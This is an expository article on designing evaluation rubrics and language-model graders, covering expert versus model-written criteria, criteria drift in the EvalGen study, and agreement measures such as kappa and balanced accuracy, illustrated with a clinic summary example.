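The argument for starting with experts is that their standards should come from their profession, not from the first few outputs they see. Teachers write marking schemes before reading essays for similar reasons. But participants in IBM's headline study struggled to write criteria before seeing any headlines. The dietitians managed better, perhaps because advising clients is their job and an interviewer asked them what information the answer should include. Even so, they wrote nothing about whether answers were understandable until they had read some, so the fourth stage is hard to treat as optional.

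Nobody has tested the workflow in a real project. The study did not measure whether a grader using the experts' criteria would agree with experts more often than one using the models' criteria.

Five people per group is enough to find examples of a pattern but too few to estimate how common it is. The five models wrote their criteria in August 2024 and are now well out of date. Their deliberately minimal instructions were to act as a "helpful and precise assistant" and to write one-sentence statements that are true or false. They had no examples, no professional role and no interviewer asking for specifics. The generic criteria could therefore be due to the prompt as much as to the models.

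### Newer models and better methods

Later work suggests that newer models alone do not solve the problem. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,147 pairs of answers with known human preferences. Two annotators independently wrote a yes-or-no rubric from each instruction, without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged the two versions. Seven models then picked the better answer in each pair, once using their own rubrics and once using the human ones. GPT-5.1 chose correctly in 54.6 percent of cases with its own rubrics and 82.9 percent with the human rubrics. Across the seven models, the human rubrics raised accuracy by 22 to 28 percentage points.

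One user in the collection asked what 120,000 would grow to in 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to ask for the rate. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic but not whether the question could be answered without a rate, so it favoured an answer that assumed 3 percent.

The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary outputs, because the researchers selected pairs of answers that mislead graders. In many of them, the worse answer was longer or better formatted. Extra computation did little to close the gap. With Gemini 3 Flash, accuracy stayed at about 57 percent no matter how many rubrics the model generated for each instruction, while two human criteria raised it to 75 percent.

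#### Borrowing from similar rubrics

Models tend to write generic criteria, and one remedy is to show them specific ones. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) does this with the physicians' rubrics from HealthBench. For each new health question, a search program finds the 20 most similar questions in a training set and adds them to the prompt with their rubrics. A fairly small model, Qwen3-14B, then writes a rubric for the new question. The "domain knowledge" this method retrieves therefore consists of rubrics physicians have already written, rather than textbooks or guidelines.

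The model's rubrics missed 56 percent of the physicians' criteria without examples and 41 percent with retrieval, by an automatic measure of similarity. Retrieval also reduced the share of the model's criteria that matched nothing in the physicians' rubric from 56 to 42 percent, but more of the model's criteria repeated each other.

Dhole and Agichtein also had a grader score one physician-written reply per question under both kinds of rubric. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, was 0.43 without examples, 0.47 with randomly chosen examples and 0.55 with retrieved ones. Training the model on physicians' rubrics gave a correlation of 0.46, lower than the simpler method of retrieving examples.

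One of the questions came from a woman in labour at a rural health post without a surgery unit. The physicians' rubric covers what to do if the umbilical cord comes out first, and it penalises advice that a woman in labour could not carry out on herself. The rubric the model wrote without examples had criteria for "specific red flags" and "clear, actionable steps". The one it wrote with retrieved rubrics as examples covered transport and the lack of equipment, but not the cord. It also had a criterion for recommending a birth plan, although the woman was already in labour.

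The rubric written without examples has a more serious fault. Five of its ten criteria describe good behaviour but carry negative points. For example, a reply loses two points if it "avoids making definitive diagnoses without clinical assessment". The positive criteria add up to 17 points and the negative ones to −17, so a reply that met all ten would score 0, while a reply that met only the five positive criteria would get full marks.

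This kind of mistake may explain why the physicians' replies averaged −0.04 under rubrics the model wrote unaided and 0.37 under the physicians' own. Random examples were enough to raise the average to 0.40. Examples therefore help partly by teaching the model how the points work, which has little to do with medicine.

Retrieval also requires existing expert rubrics for similar tasks. HealthBench has thousands, but a clinic writing its first rubric has none, so the method can reuse experts' work but can't replace it.

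#### Asking the model to play several roles

In *Many Voices, One Reward* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), one model writes criteria without expert material. It does this in five separate roles: user, domain expert, educator, AI researcher and linguist. In each role, the model receives the question and a sample answer, writes a short list of yes-or-no criteria, and gives each criterion a weight from 1 to 3. A program then combines the lists and removes exact duplicates.

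When a user asked for an analysis of every company listed on the NASDAQ, a single generic prompt produced a rubric that gave credit for listing them all. The combined rubric graded answers on whether they acknowledged that covering every company was impractical and set a narrower scope. Using the roles can therefore bring out the kind of objection missing from the interest-rate example.

The five roles considerably improved accuracy on RewardBench-2, a standard test in which a scorer must rank the correct answers to a question above all the wrong ones. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, did this for 64.4 percent of questions with a single prompt that included a sample answer, and for 74.5 percent with the five roles. Without a sample answer, accuracy was only 52.3 percent. This qualifies the advice not to show outputs to models that write criteria, because seeing an output can make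 a model's criteria more useful even if it also draws the model's attention to what the output already contains.

Having more criteria might have helped regardless of their content, so Fu and colleagues also ran the single prompt five times with a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, and combined the results. This reached 43.9 percent, compared with 51.2 percent for the five roles. The domain expert role alone scored 33.0 percent, the lowest of the five, although its prompt claimed at least 15 years of experience in the field. This is weak evidence about real specialist tasks, because the questions were general and the model was small. These tests measure whether rubrics favour correct or popular answers and do not compare the criteria with those of practising experts, so it remains unknown whether the domain expert role would produce a dietitian's limits on sugar and fibre.

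#### Testing and researching the draft

*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) addresses the tendency of model-written criteria to describe what is present. A model drafts a rubric, then writes deliberately bad answers that the rubric may fail to catch. A separate reviewer sees only the task and the answer and looks for defects. Any defects the rubric missed become new criteria. The method also removes criteria that a weak model's answers meet clearly more often than a strong model's.

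Tkachenko and colleagues ranked answers from eight models using expert rubrics and rubrics that GPT-5.1 generated for the same tasks. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.36 with GPT-5.1's first drafts and 0.43 after two rounds of refinement. Two experts' rubrics would not rank the answers identically either, so a correlation of 1 isn't a realistic target. Still, many answers are in a different order at 0.43, and the researchers recommend that experts always review and improve the generated rubrics.

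The most encouraging results come from finance, where many missing details can be looked up. *FinAutoRubric* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) found that simple methods named between 47 and 95 percent of the points in expert rubrics, but often without the value that a correct answer should contain. When GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a rubric in one step, it matched both the point and the value for 33 to 46 percent of expert criteria, depending on the benchmark. The cereal example showed the same problem in a model more than two generations older.

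In the full method, GPT-5.6 Sol researches each value and Claude Opus 5 reopens the sources and recalculates it, both following reusable guidance written by experts. The matches rose to between 41 and 81 percent. Three analysts at the company behind the method compared 45 generated rubrics with the expert originals, without knowing which was which, and each preferred the generated ones overall. Some of the expert rubrics contained errors. The analysts' preference may partly reflect their firm's conventions, but it shows that a carefully researched draft can compete with an expert's when experts have written the guidance and the answers can be checked against company filings.

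### When a model's draft is enough to start from

A model can draft criteria for requirements that are in the prompt or that someone can look up. For the clinic's summaries, it could quickly draft checks for the word limit, the six fields, agreement with the transcript and personal information. For the follow-up field, it would be more likely to draft a criterion such as "clear and complete" than one requiring every symptom and time limit the doctor named, because the need for those details came from how the nurses use the summaries.

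The draft is also more useful when good rubrics exist for similar tasks and when a model can check the expected values against reliable sources. It is a poor substitute for an expert when the standard depends on professional judgment, when a request may rest on a false premise, or when an omission could hurt someone. In those cases, a long, plausible list can make a developer think the work is nearly finished.

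An expert should therefore write down their own criteria before opening the model's draft, so that it doesn't steer what they think of. The dietitians each wrote about seven criteria in ten minutes per prompt, so this need not take long. The expert can then compare the lists, correct the model's version and read some outputs for faults that neither list covers. Before anyone uses the rubric, the developer should also test it by scoring one answer that the expert considers excellent and one that the expert considers dangerous, which would have immediately shown that the childbirth rubric was faulty.

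## How criteria change as outputs are read

Criteria may still change once grading starts. For example, a nurse who has written that the follow-up field must be complete may decide after grading thirty summaries that a complete field need not include the clinic's opening hours. Shankar and colleagues observed this criteria drift when nine people tried EvalGen. The term covers changes in how people interpret a criterion as well as changes to the list.

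### The EvalGen user study

Shankar and colleagues recruited participants through a post on Twitter and took the first nine who had built a language-model system for a company or product. They included software engineers, machine learning scientists, startup executives and consultants. Each met the researchers on Zoom and had up to 40 minutes to use the tool while thinking aloud.

The researchers supplied 100 tweets and a prompt with instructions for GPT-3.5-Turbo to extract up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each tweet, describe each entity in a sentence, and not extract hashtags. The participants had to build validators for the outputs. Three participants changed the prompt, including one who switched the task to sentiment analysis.

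Six participants had EvalGen propose criteria straight away, and a seventh wrote one criterion before doing the same. The other two first graded five to ten outputs, marking two to four of them as bad. Participants typically deleted some of the proposed criteria and added one or two of their own, then graded more outputs while the tool wrote and tested candidate validators. Some stopped after ten outputs, while others kept going for up to ten minutes. At the end, participants looked at how well the chosen validators matched their grades and ran the validators on all 100 outputs. More than half said they would have liked more time to revise their validators further.

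The participants then rated the statement "I felt like the assertions aligned with my grades" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), where "assertions" means validators. The ratings were 6, 5, 3, 4, 5, 3, 1, 2 and 5. Shankar and colleagues attribute the low ratings mainly to people's uncertainty about their own criteria, since five participants said things like "I guess" in a questioning tone while grading. The ratings give little support to this explanation. The five participants in whom the researchers saw drift gave an average rating of 4.0, and the other four gave 3.5. That difference is too small to mean anything among nine people, but it does not point to drift as the main cause of the low ratings.

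Some of the mismatch came from the validators. All the participants had a criterion against hashtags. One meant that the entity Nike should not be extracted from #Nike at all, while another wanted it extracted without the # sign. EvalGen gave both a code check that searched for the # character, which suited only the second participant. More grading would not have helped the first, because all the candidate checks missed the intended meaning in similar ways.

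Drift took two forms, and the same five participants showed both. In the first, they saw a kind of bad output they had not expected and wanted to add a criterion for it. EvalGen did not let them do this while grading, so they had to finish the round and start another. One of the two participants who had graded first said this had revealed rules that were not in the prompt.

In the second form, people changed how they interpreted a criterion they already had. Two participants required the extracted entities to be proper nouns, and at first they failed any output containing an entity that wasn't. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. This kind of change is easy to miss because a person can start interpreting a criterion differently without changing its wording.

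The change from "all" to "most" also affects only outputs with three entities, exactly two of them proper nouns, such as a list of Serena Williams, Wimbledon and "tennis". These outputs go from bad to good. The prompt allowed at most three entities, and when there are only one or two, "more than half" still requires all of them to be proper nouns.

One of these two participants also twice marked an output as bad, despite not believing it was, to stay consistent with earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues remark that this may be good labelling practice but is bad for alignment. The label records a view the person no longer holds, and the tool then searches for validators that reproduce it. Two labels from one person are too few to show how common this is. It is also hard to detect unless people think aloud, because the labels look consistent.

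### What a change does to the labels

Suppose one of these participants has labelled 20 outputs, and proper nouns are the only criterion. Under the old, strict reading, six outputs are bad. Four of those contain two proper nouns out of three entities, so only two are bad under the new, loose reading. A grader that matched the old labels perfectly still fails all six. Measured against the new labels, it wrongly fails four of the 18 good outputs, or 22 percent. Its agreement across all 20 drops from 100 to 80 percent, although the grader has not changed.

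If the person instead starts with the loose reading and becomes strict, a grader that matched the old labels still agrees with the person on 16 of 20 outputs, but its errors are of a different kind. It passes four of the six outputs the person now considers bad and fails no good ones. A clinic would usually prefer the first situation, where staff waste time on good summaries, to the second, where bad summaries get through.

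A change halfway through is harder to notice. Suppose the person switches from a strict reading to a loose one after the tenth of 20 outputs and leaves the earlier labels alone. Suppose also that each half contains three outputs that are bad under the strict reading, and that one of the three is also bad under the loose reading. The person then labels three outputs bad in the first half and one in the second. A grader that always applies the strict reading disagrees with two of the labels, as does one that always applies the loose reading. Both score 18 out of 20, so the score doesn't distinguish the grader that fits the person's present view from the one that doesn't. A developer could work for days tuning the grader to remove a disagreement that comes from the labels.

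### Discovery, construction or anchoring

Some changes in labels are noise. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) found in *Consistency is Key* that annotators contradict their own earlier answers about 25 percent of the time across four language tasks. Careless slips should change labels from "good" to "bad" about as often as from "bad" to "good", while drift in an annotator's standard moves labels mostly in one direction.

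Researchers found such one-way changes long before anyone graded the outputs of language models. In *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014) introduced the term "concept evolution" for changes in a labeller's idea of a category, such as spam or travel-related web pages. In *Better Machine Learning Through Data*, Amershi (2016) reports that nine machine learning experts labelled the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, they gave the same label 81.7 percent of the time, so about 37 labels per person changed. For six of the nine, a statistical test showed that the changes favoured one direction more than noise would explain.

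There are at least three explanations for such changes, and they have different consequences for whose labels, and which labels, a developer should trust.

The first is discovery, in which the person held the standard all along and the outputs brought it to mind. This fits what is known about tacit knowledge, and the nurse who could explain what was wrong with a vague follow-up field only after seeing one. Annotators also seem to get better at telling categories apart. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labelled techniques of social influence in texts, then labelled the same texts again after the main work. They used almost the same number of labels (1,821 and 1,816), but on average kept only 65 percent of the labels for each technique. Many of the changes replaced a broad category with a more specific one. Annotators kept only 41 percent of their labels for "liking", an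 abstract category, but 75 percent of those for "door-in-the-face", where someone makes an outrageous request so that the next one seems modest. However, these annotators were learning categories defined by someone else, so the result shows that practice sharpens judgment, not that it uncovers a hidden standard.

The second explanation is that the person had no view and constructed one when they had to grade. Paul Slovic's "The Construction of Preference" (1995) argues that people often work out their preferences when asked for them, and that the way they are asked affects the result. In experiments he published with Sarah Lichtenstein in 1971, many people chose a bet with a good chance of a small win over a bet with a small chance of a large win, yet many of the same people put a higher price on the second bet. Few of the EvalGen participants can have had a settled opinion on lists in which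 two of three items were proper nouns. If they constructed one, asking them for an overall grade might produce a different standard from asking for a verdict on each criterion.

The third is anchoring, where the standard moves towards whatever the model produces. The proper-noun criterion could be an example, because the two participants relaxed it after seeing how the model behaved. Szymanski and colleagues raise the same doubt about their dietitians and teachers, whose new criteria may reflect the particular answers they had read.

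Experiments show that the examples people see can change how they apply a category, without their intending it. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) had people sort dots into blue and not blue. When blue dots became rare, people started to call purple dots blue. When threatening faces became rare, they started to see neutral faces as threatening, and when unethical requests became rare, they started to reject harmless ones. Warning people about the effect or paying them to resist it did not prevent it. By analogy, a nurse grading summaries might begin to fail some that would have passed a month earlier, only because an improved prompt has made very bad ones rare.

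The effect can also go the other way. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) point out that in visual search, such as looking for a weapon in an X-ray image, people usually become more reluctant to report a target when targets are rare. Whether people got feedback on their answers was critical, so it is hard to predict which way a nurse's standard would move. Pooling several people's labels may not help either. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) presents evidence that the bias in individual judgments can carry over to a crowd's judgment. These effects matter for tools like EvalGen, which deliberately show the user a mixture of likely good and likely bad outputs, so that the share of bad ones differs from the real share.

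Teachers' experience is compatible with all three explanations. According to work on the grading program Gradescope, cited by Shankar and colleagues, instructors often update their rubrics as they mark to reflect common errors. A teacher may recognise an error they had forgotten to list (discovery), have to decide on the spot how many points to deduct for it (construction), or treat it leniently because half the class made it (anchoring).

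An experiment could distinguish these explanations. Suppose 40 nurses each read 50 summaries in a random order, with half the nurses reading a weak model's outputs and the other half a strong model's. All the nurses then write down their criteria, grade the same 50 new summaries, and grade those again a month later. If the nurses are discovering a standard they share as professionals, the two groups should end up with similar criteria, and most labels should stay the same in the second grading. If they are anchoring on what they read, the groups should differ according to the model. If they are constructing their criteria as they read, even nurses in the same group should differ, depending on which summaries they happened to read first, and their grades would probably change a month later. The EvalGen study could not tell these apart because it used one model's outputs for the shared task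 and had no second session.

If people discover their standards by reading outputs, their latest labels are the best ones. If they anchor on the outputs instead, the earliest labels may be better, and a developer who keeps updating the rubric gradually lowers the standard to what the model can do. There is some evidence that later judgments are not always better. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people evaluated chatbot answers in two rounds. They became more familiar with the criteria but not necessarily more accurate, and they still confused one criterion with another. One second-round evaluator gave mostly positive marks that seemed to reward length and apparent effort more than factual accuracy.

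### Whether criteria ever settle

Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can completely determine the criteria before people have judged outputs. They doubt that another hour or two of grading would have settled the criteria, because participants were adapting them to the outputs and new outputs keep coming. They compare this with the law, where new cases keep reopening the meaning of old rules. Their example is the 1964 US Supreme Court case in which Justice Potter Stewart declined to define obscenity but wrote that he knew it when he saw it.

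The first of these two claims has better support. The participants did find criteria by grading, and so did the dietitians who only thought about whether answers were easy to understand after reading some. But a study of nine people can't show that setting criteria beforehand is "impossible". Some criteria can be fixed in advance, such as a word limit or a legal ban on releasing names. The participants were also developers working mostly on a task that wasn't their own, and they had little reason to have thought about proper nouns before. Someone who indexes names for a newspaper might already have decided how to handle them.

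A 40-minute session provides very little evidence about the second claim, that criteria never settle. Two later studies suggest that they can settle fairly quickly, at least temporarily.

*iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool with which people write a rubric, have GPT-4.1 apply it to a text, and revise the rubric if they dislike the result. Six people used it in sessions of about 45 minutes, first for an advertisement and then for a kind of writing they chose, such as science fiction or technical documentation. After the first draft, they needed an average of 1.9 rounds of revision to be satisfied. One participant noticed that their criterion for organisation also covered grammar, and narrowed it to structure. Another said that grading with a new rubric "helps me spot flaws in my rubric right away".

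This confirms that using a rubric prompts people to revise it, and the revisions stopped after about two rounds. But participants applied each rubric to a piece of writing, while a rubric for a product has to work on thousands of outputs. The tool also scored the rubrics and suggested improvements, which may have prompted some of the changes. One participant said that judging the rubric and the text together felt "like my brain was splitting in two", so people may have said they were satisfied because they were tired.

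The other study also involved three of EvalGen's developers. *Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) introduces Attune, a tool for scoring large sets of texts. A model compares pairs of texts and gives reasons for each verdict, and the tool turns the reasons into a list of criteria. Eight domain experts, including an emergency surgeon and a teaching assistant, each used Attune for 35 to 40 minutes. Five of them added one or two criteria, and five deleted between one and three. The surgeon added the patient's age because blood loss is more serious in children. After first inspecting the list, the experts rarely returned to it and spent most of the remaining time on how the criteria should combine into a score.

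That is evidence against endless drift, though the tool may have hidden some of it. Participants often wanted to edit a criterion's definition, but the interface mainly let them accept or delete the criterion, and several tried deleting criteria and adding them back with new definitions. This made changes like the one from "all" to "most" awkward. The experts also started from a list based on the whole set of texts, which left them less to discover. One of them said that without such a list it is easy to be too harsh on the first few essays. In an earlier study by the same group, 12 practitioners had no starting list and found their criteria bit by bit, and one wondered whether the list would ever be complete.

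The list of criteria for one task and one set of texts can probably settle within an hour or so, especially if the person starts with a good draft. How people interpret and weigh the criteria probably takes longer to settle. Nobody in these studies came back after a few weeks, and labels can shift noticeably in that time, according to Amershi's figures. A new model or kind of input can also produce faults that nobody has seen, so a settled rubric may have to change again after deployment.

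### Working with criteria that change

The simplest precaution is to read outputs before finalising the criteria. Both EvalGen participants who graded outputs first were glad they had. One of the others regretted not doing so and said "you should enforce that we all look at at least 20 examples first". The nurse can write a first list of criteria, but should grade 20 summaries before finalising the wording for the grader. If some of the summaries come from a different model or an older prompt, the nurse is less likely to mistake one model's typical output for the standard.

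Twenty summaries reveal only the common faults, so the clinic could have the nurse keep reading until, say, 30 summaries in a row have led to no change in the criteria. If one summary in ten still called for a change, a run of 30 with no changes would happen only about 4 percent of the time. This assumes the summaries come in random order and the nurse is still paying attention at the end.

Grading each criterion separately also helps. With EvalGen's single overall grade, three participants found it hard to keep all the criteria in mind, and four wanted to see or give grades for each one. Separate labels take longer to give, but they save work when a criterion changes. If the nurse has recorded only that 30 of 100 summaries are bad, and the clinic then relaxes the length limit, somebody has to go through all 30 to find out which were bad only because of their length.

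Every change to the rubric should create a new version, and each label should carry the version number it was made under. An entry in the version history might read: "Version 3: 'all' changed to 'most' for proper nouns, because lists with two out of three are useful. Four labels changed." The history makes it easy to answer two questions in *LLJ Cards* (2026), a reporting checklist for graders: whether the criteria changed after the grader was tuned, and what rule decided when to stop.

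The procedure for updating a rubric should allow criteria to be loosened as well as tightened. In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026), a model revises a baseline rubric using experts' critiques of outputs. It keeps or strengthens each existing criterion, and adds a new one only where the critiques reveal a gap. This prevents casual loosening, but it also leaves a reviewer no way to change "all" to "most" in a criterion when there is good reason to.

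#### Relabelling after a change

The direction of a change determines which labels need rechecking. When a criterion becomes looser, outputs that passed will still pass, so only the failures need rechecking, which are six of the 20 outputs in the proper-noun example. When it becomes stricter, only the passes can change, and the reverse example has 18 of them. A new criterion has to be checked on every output, including those the person called good before thinking of it.

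*Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (2026) describes a method for updating labels when a definition changes. It relabels cases automatically where the new definition is exact, and sends people only the cases where it requires interpretation. For example, a program can update the labels if the clinic raises its length limit from 170 to 180 words, but a nurse has to check the outputs if the clinic changes what counts as personal information. A program can update more labels if people record what they observed along with the verdict. If the EvalGen participants had noted the number of proper nouns in each output, they could have switched from "all" to "most" without rereading anything.

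People can also put off difficult decisions. In Kulesza and colleagues' structured labelling, the labeller sorts items into named groups within the main categories and can move, merge or split the groups later. For the category "cat", one group might contain cat posters and another lions. Someone who later decides that lions don't count can move the whole group. People revised their labels more often with this method than with ordinary labelling, and were more consistent. *Revolt* (Chang, Amershi and Kamar, 2017) adapts the idea to paid online workers. Their disagreements help to group the ambiguous items, and the developer can decide on the labels afterwards. A nurse could likewise group summaries that mention a relative by name, and label them once the clinic has decided whether that is personal information.

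After relabelling, the developer has to test the grader again, because editing the criterion in its prompt may not change its verdicts. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) took 1,000 conversations from HealthBench and used a small model, Mistral-7B, to reverse the meaning of the rubric criteria. A grader that followed the criteria should have reversed its verdict every time, but verdicts reversed for 16.8 percent of the replies written by Gemma and 32.2 percent of those written by LLaMA. Some of the reversed criteria may have been faulty, since they were checked only by a manual, qualitative review. Even so, a grader that often ignores a complete reversal may well ignore a smaller edit, such as a change from "all" to "most".

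A developer can check whether a person's standard is still changing by mixing earlier outputs in with new ones without telling the person. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of stylistic contrasts in research papers, used 80 such repeats. One annotator kept 61 of the labels and the other kept 67. The first changed three labels to "annoying" and four from "annoying" to something else, which showed no sign of a shift in either direction. The second made only two changes involving that label, but their share of "annoying" labels among recent papers rose from 5.6 percent in the first batch to 10.0 percent in the second, which they labelled on a different day. The repeats contained too few changes to confirm such a shift, so it is worth tracking the share of bad labels over time as well.

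#### Keeping the final test apart

The labels that helped shape the criteria can't serve as an independent test of the grader, because the developer has fitted both the wording of the criteria and the grader to those outputs. Some outputs must therefore be kept out of development, and because of drift, it is better to label them at the end. If the clinic samples 150 summaries, it can set 50 aside unread and develop the criteria and the grader on the other 100. The nurse labels the 50 only when both are final, so that the labels reflect the final criteria.

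If the nurse changes their mind while labelling those 50, they should finish the set using the written version of the criteria and note separately where they now disagree with it. The EvalGen participant who graded for consistency did something similar, but recorded only the grade, not the disagreement. The clinic can use the nurse's labels to report how well the grader applies the written version, and the notes to write the next one. It then adds the 50 summaries to the development set and needs 50 new ones to test the next version. Labelling those will take the nurse about an hour and forty minutes, at two minutes per summary.

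## Measuring whether a grader agrees with the experts

Once the nurse has labelled some summaries, the clinic can run its grader on the same ones and compare the verdicts. Suppose the nurse calls 80 of 100 summaries good and 20 bad, with these results:

| | Grader fails it | Grader passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse calls it bad | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Nurse calls it good | 8 | 72 | 80 |

The nurse and the grader agree on 84 summaries, only four more than the 80 they would agree on if the grader passed everything.

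### The common measures

The next table applies seven measures to three cases. In the formulas, *a* is the number of bad summaries the grader fails (12), *b* the bad ones it passes (8), *c* the good ones it fails (8), *d* the good ones it passes (72), and *n* the total. The last column shows the clinic's grader when bad summaries are rare. Of 1,000 summaries, 20 are bad, and the grader fails 12 of those and 98 of the 980 good ones.

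| Measure | Formula | Clinic's grader | Grader that passes everything | Clinic's grader, 2% bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | (*a* + *d*) ÷ *n* | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Coverage (C) | *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*) | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| False failure rate (F) | *c* ÷ (*c* + *d*) | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Alignment | 2C(1 − F) ÷ (C + 1 − F) | 0.72 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Cohen's kappa | (observed − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.16 |
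| Macro F1 | average of 2*a* ÷ (2*a* + *b* + *c*) and 2*d* ÷ (2*d* + *b* + *c*) | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 1 − observed ÷ chance disagreement | 0.50 | −0.11 | 0.13 |

Coverage is the share of bad outputs that the grader fails, and the false failure rate is the share of good outputs that it fails. The two rates have to be read together, because a grader that failed everything would have perfect coverage. Shankar and colleagues define both for a whole set of validators and count an output as failed if any validator fails it, so adding a validator can never lower either rate. If the nurse gives only overall labels, coverage can include outputs that the grader failed for the wrong reason. A summary that leaks a name counts as caught even if the grader failed it only for being too long.

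Bad outputs that a grader passes are also harder to notice than good outputs it fails. When the nine people who tried EvalGen checked its validators on outputs they had not graded, eight looked through the failed outputs to see whether each deserved to fail. Only one went through the table output by output to look for bad outputs that had passed.

EvalGen's alignment score is the harmonic mean of coverage (the share of bad outputs caught) and one minus the false failure rate. A harmonic mean is low when either part is low, so a grader that passes everything scores 0. But the score weights both kinds of error equally. In an offline test, EvalGen's validators for summaries of doctor–patient calls caught a third of the 27 bad outputs and wrongly failed a tenth of the good ones, for an alignment of 48 percent. Its validators for product descriptions scored 66 percent and caught 73 percent of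 the bad descriptions. They also failed 39 percent of the good ones, which would be unacceptable to a shop that had to rewrite each failed description by hand.

Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance. The nurse and the grader each call 80 percent of the summaries good. If both assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 percent. Their observed agreement is 84 percent, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.50, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa does not show whether the errors are misses or false failures. It also depends on how common bad outputs are. In the last column it drops to 0.16, although the grader recognises good and bad summaries as well as before. A fixed threshold for kappa is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the share of bad outputs.

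Macro F1 averages two F1 scores, one for finding bad outputs and one for finding good ones. Each is the harmonic mean of recall and precision. For bad outputs, for example, recall is the share of bad outputs that the grader fails, and precision is the share of failed outputs that are bad. When most outputs are good, the F1 score for good outputs is high almost automatically, which is why the useless grader still gets 0.44. Macro F1 also falls when bad outputs become rare, because false failures then outnumber real ones.

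Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters, with missing labels and with ordered scales. It is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if the labels were shuffled among the outputs and raters. With two raters and yes-or-no labels it nearly equals kappa, and it has the same weakness when bad outputs are rare. If a clinic computes one alpha for five nurses and a grader together, alpha can be high even if the grader often disagrees with the nurses, because the nurses agree closely with one another.

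Kendall's tau compares rankings, for example when the clinic wants to know which of five prompts gives the best summaries. It takes every pair of prompts and counts how many the nurse and the grader put in the same order:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Five prompts make ten pairs, so swapping two neighbours in the ranking gives a tau of (9 − 1) ÷ 10 = 0.8. Tau can be 1 even if the grader fails twice as many summaries as the nurse for every prompt. Tau helps the clinic choose a prompt but does not show whether that prompt is good enough.

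#### Choosing among graders

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend scoring graders by balanced accuracy, the average of coverage and one minus the false failure rate. The clinic's grader scores 0.75. Balanced accuracy does not change with the share of bad outputs, and it ranks graders in the same order as Youden's *J*, which is coverage minus the false failure rate, here 0.50. A change in the true share of bad outputs changes the share that the grader fails by *J* times as much. If a better prompt cuts the true share of bad summaries from 20 to 10 percent, the share that the grader fails drops only from 20 to 15 percent.

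In one of Collot and colleagues' examples, 83 of 1,000 outputs violate a safety policy. Grader A misses 20 of them and wrongly fails 133 harmless outputs, while grader B misses 36 and wrongly fails 69. B scores higher on raw agreement, F1 and macro F1, but A scores higher on balanced accuracy. They call A the correct choice, and it is for their purpose of comparing how often different models misbehave. A catches 16 more violations than B but raises 64 more false alarms, so for a team that has to act on each verdict, A is better only if a missed violation does more harm than four false alarms.

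They also simulated 100,000 choices among three graders. In 75 percent of them, balanced accuracy picked the grader that ranked models best, compared with 71 percent for macro F1 and 68 percent for raw agreement. They drew the graders' error rates at random between 0 and 1, so many graders were worse than guessing. The gaps may be different among graders that anyone would seriously consider using.

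For the clinic, the most useful report gives both coverage and the false failure rate for each criterion, along with the four counts behind them. Readers can calculate most of the other measures from those counts.

### How much 100 labels can show

Coverage in the example rests on only 20 bad summaries. Statisticians often use the Wilson interval for such a proportion. For an observed share *p* among *m* cases, the 95 percent interval is

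(*p* + *z*²/2*m* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*m* + *z*²/4*m*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*m*), with *z* = 1.96.

For 12 out of 20, this gives a range of 0.39 to 0.78, so the clinic's grader might miss most bad summaries or fewer than a quarter of them. The false failure rate is estimated from 80 summaries, so its range is narrower, at 0.05 to 0.19. Even if the grader had caught all 20 bad summaries, its true coverage could be as low as 0.84.

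Bad outputs are usually rarer than good ones, so the clinic must label many summaries to find enough bad ones. If it keeps only 50 summaries for the final test, about ten will be bad, and if the grader catches six of those, the confidence interval for coverage runs from 0.31 to 0.83. The clinic would need about 80 bad summaries to narrow that to roughly 0.49 to 0.70, so the nurse would have to label 400 in all. At two minutes each, that would take more than 13 hours.

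Labeling mostly summaries that the grader failed turns up more bad ones per label, but it distorts coverage. Suppose the nurse labels all 20 summaries that the grader failed but only 20 of the 80 that it passed. The nurse will find 12 bad ones in the first group and about two in the second, so coverage appears to be 12 out of 14, or 0.86. To correct this, the clinic has to count each label from the second group four times, because each represents four summaries. Coverage is then 0.60. EvalGen alternates between likely good and likely bad outputs when choosing which ones people grade, which distorts coverage in the same way if it is calculated from those outputs alone.

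### Why the grader needs fresh labels

The clinic keeps its test summaries out of development because a grader can overfit the labels used to build it. This can happen even when a tool only chooses among finished graders. Suppose the tool writes ten candidates, each with a true coverage of 0.60, and tests them on 16 labelled outputs, five of them bad. Each candidate has an 8 percent chance of catching all five by luck. If their errors are independent, there is a 55 percent chance that at least one candidate does so. The tool would then select that candidate and report a coverage of 1, although its true coverage is still 0.60.

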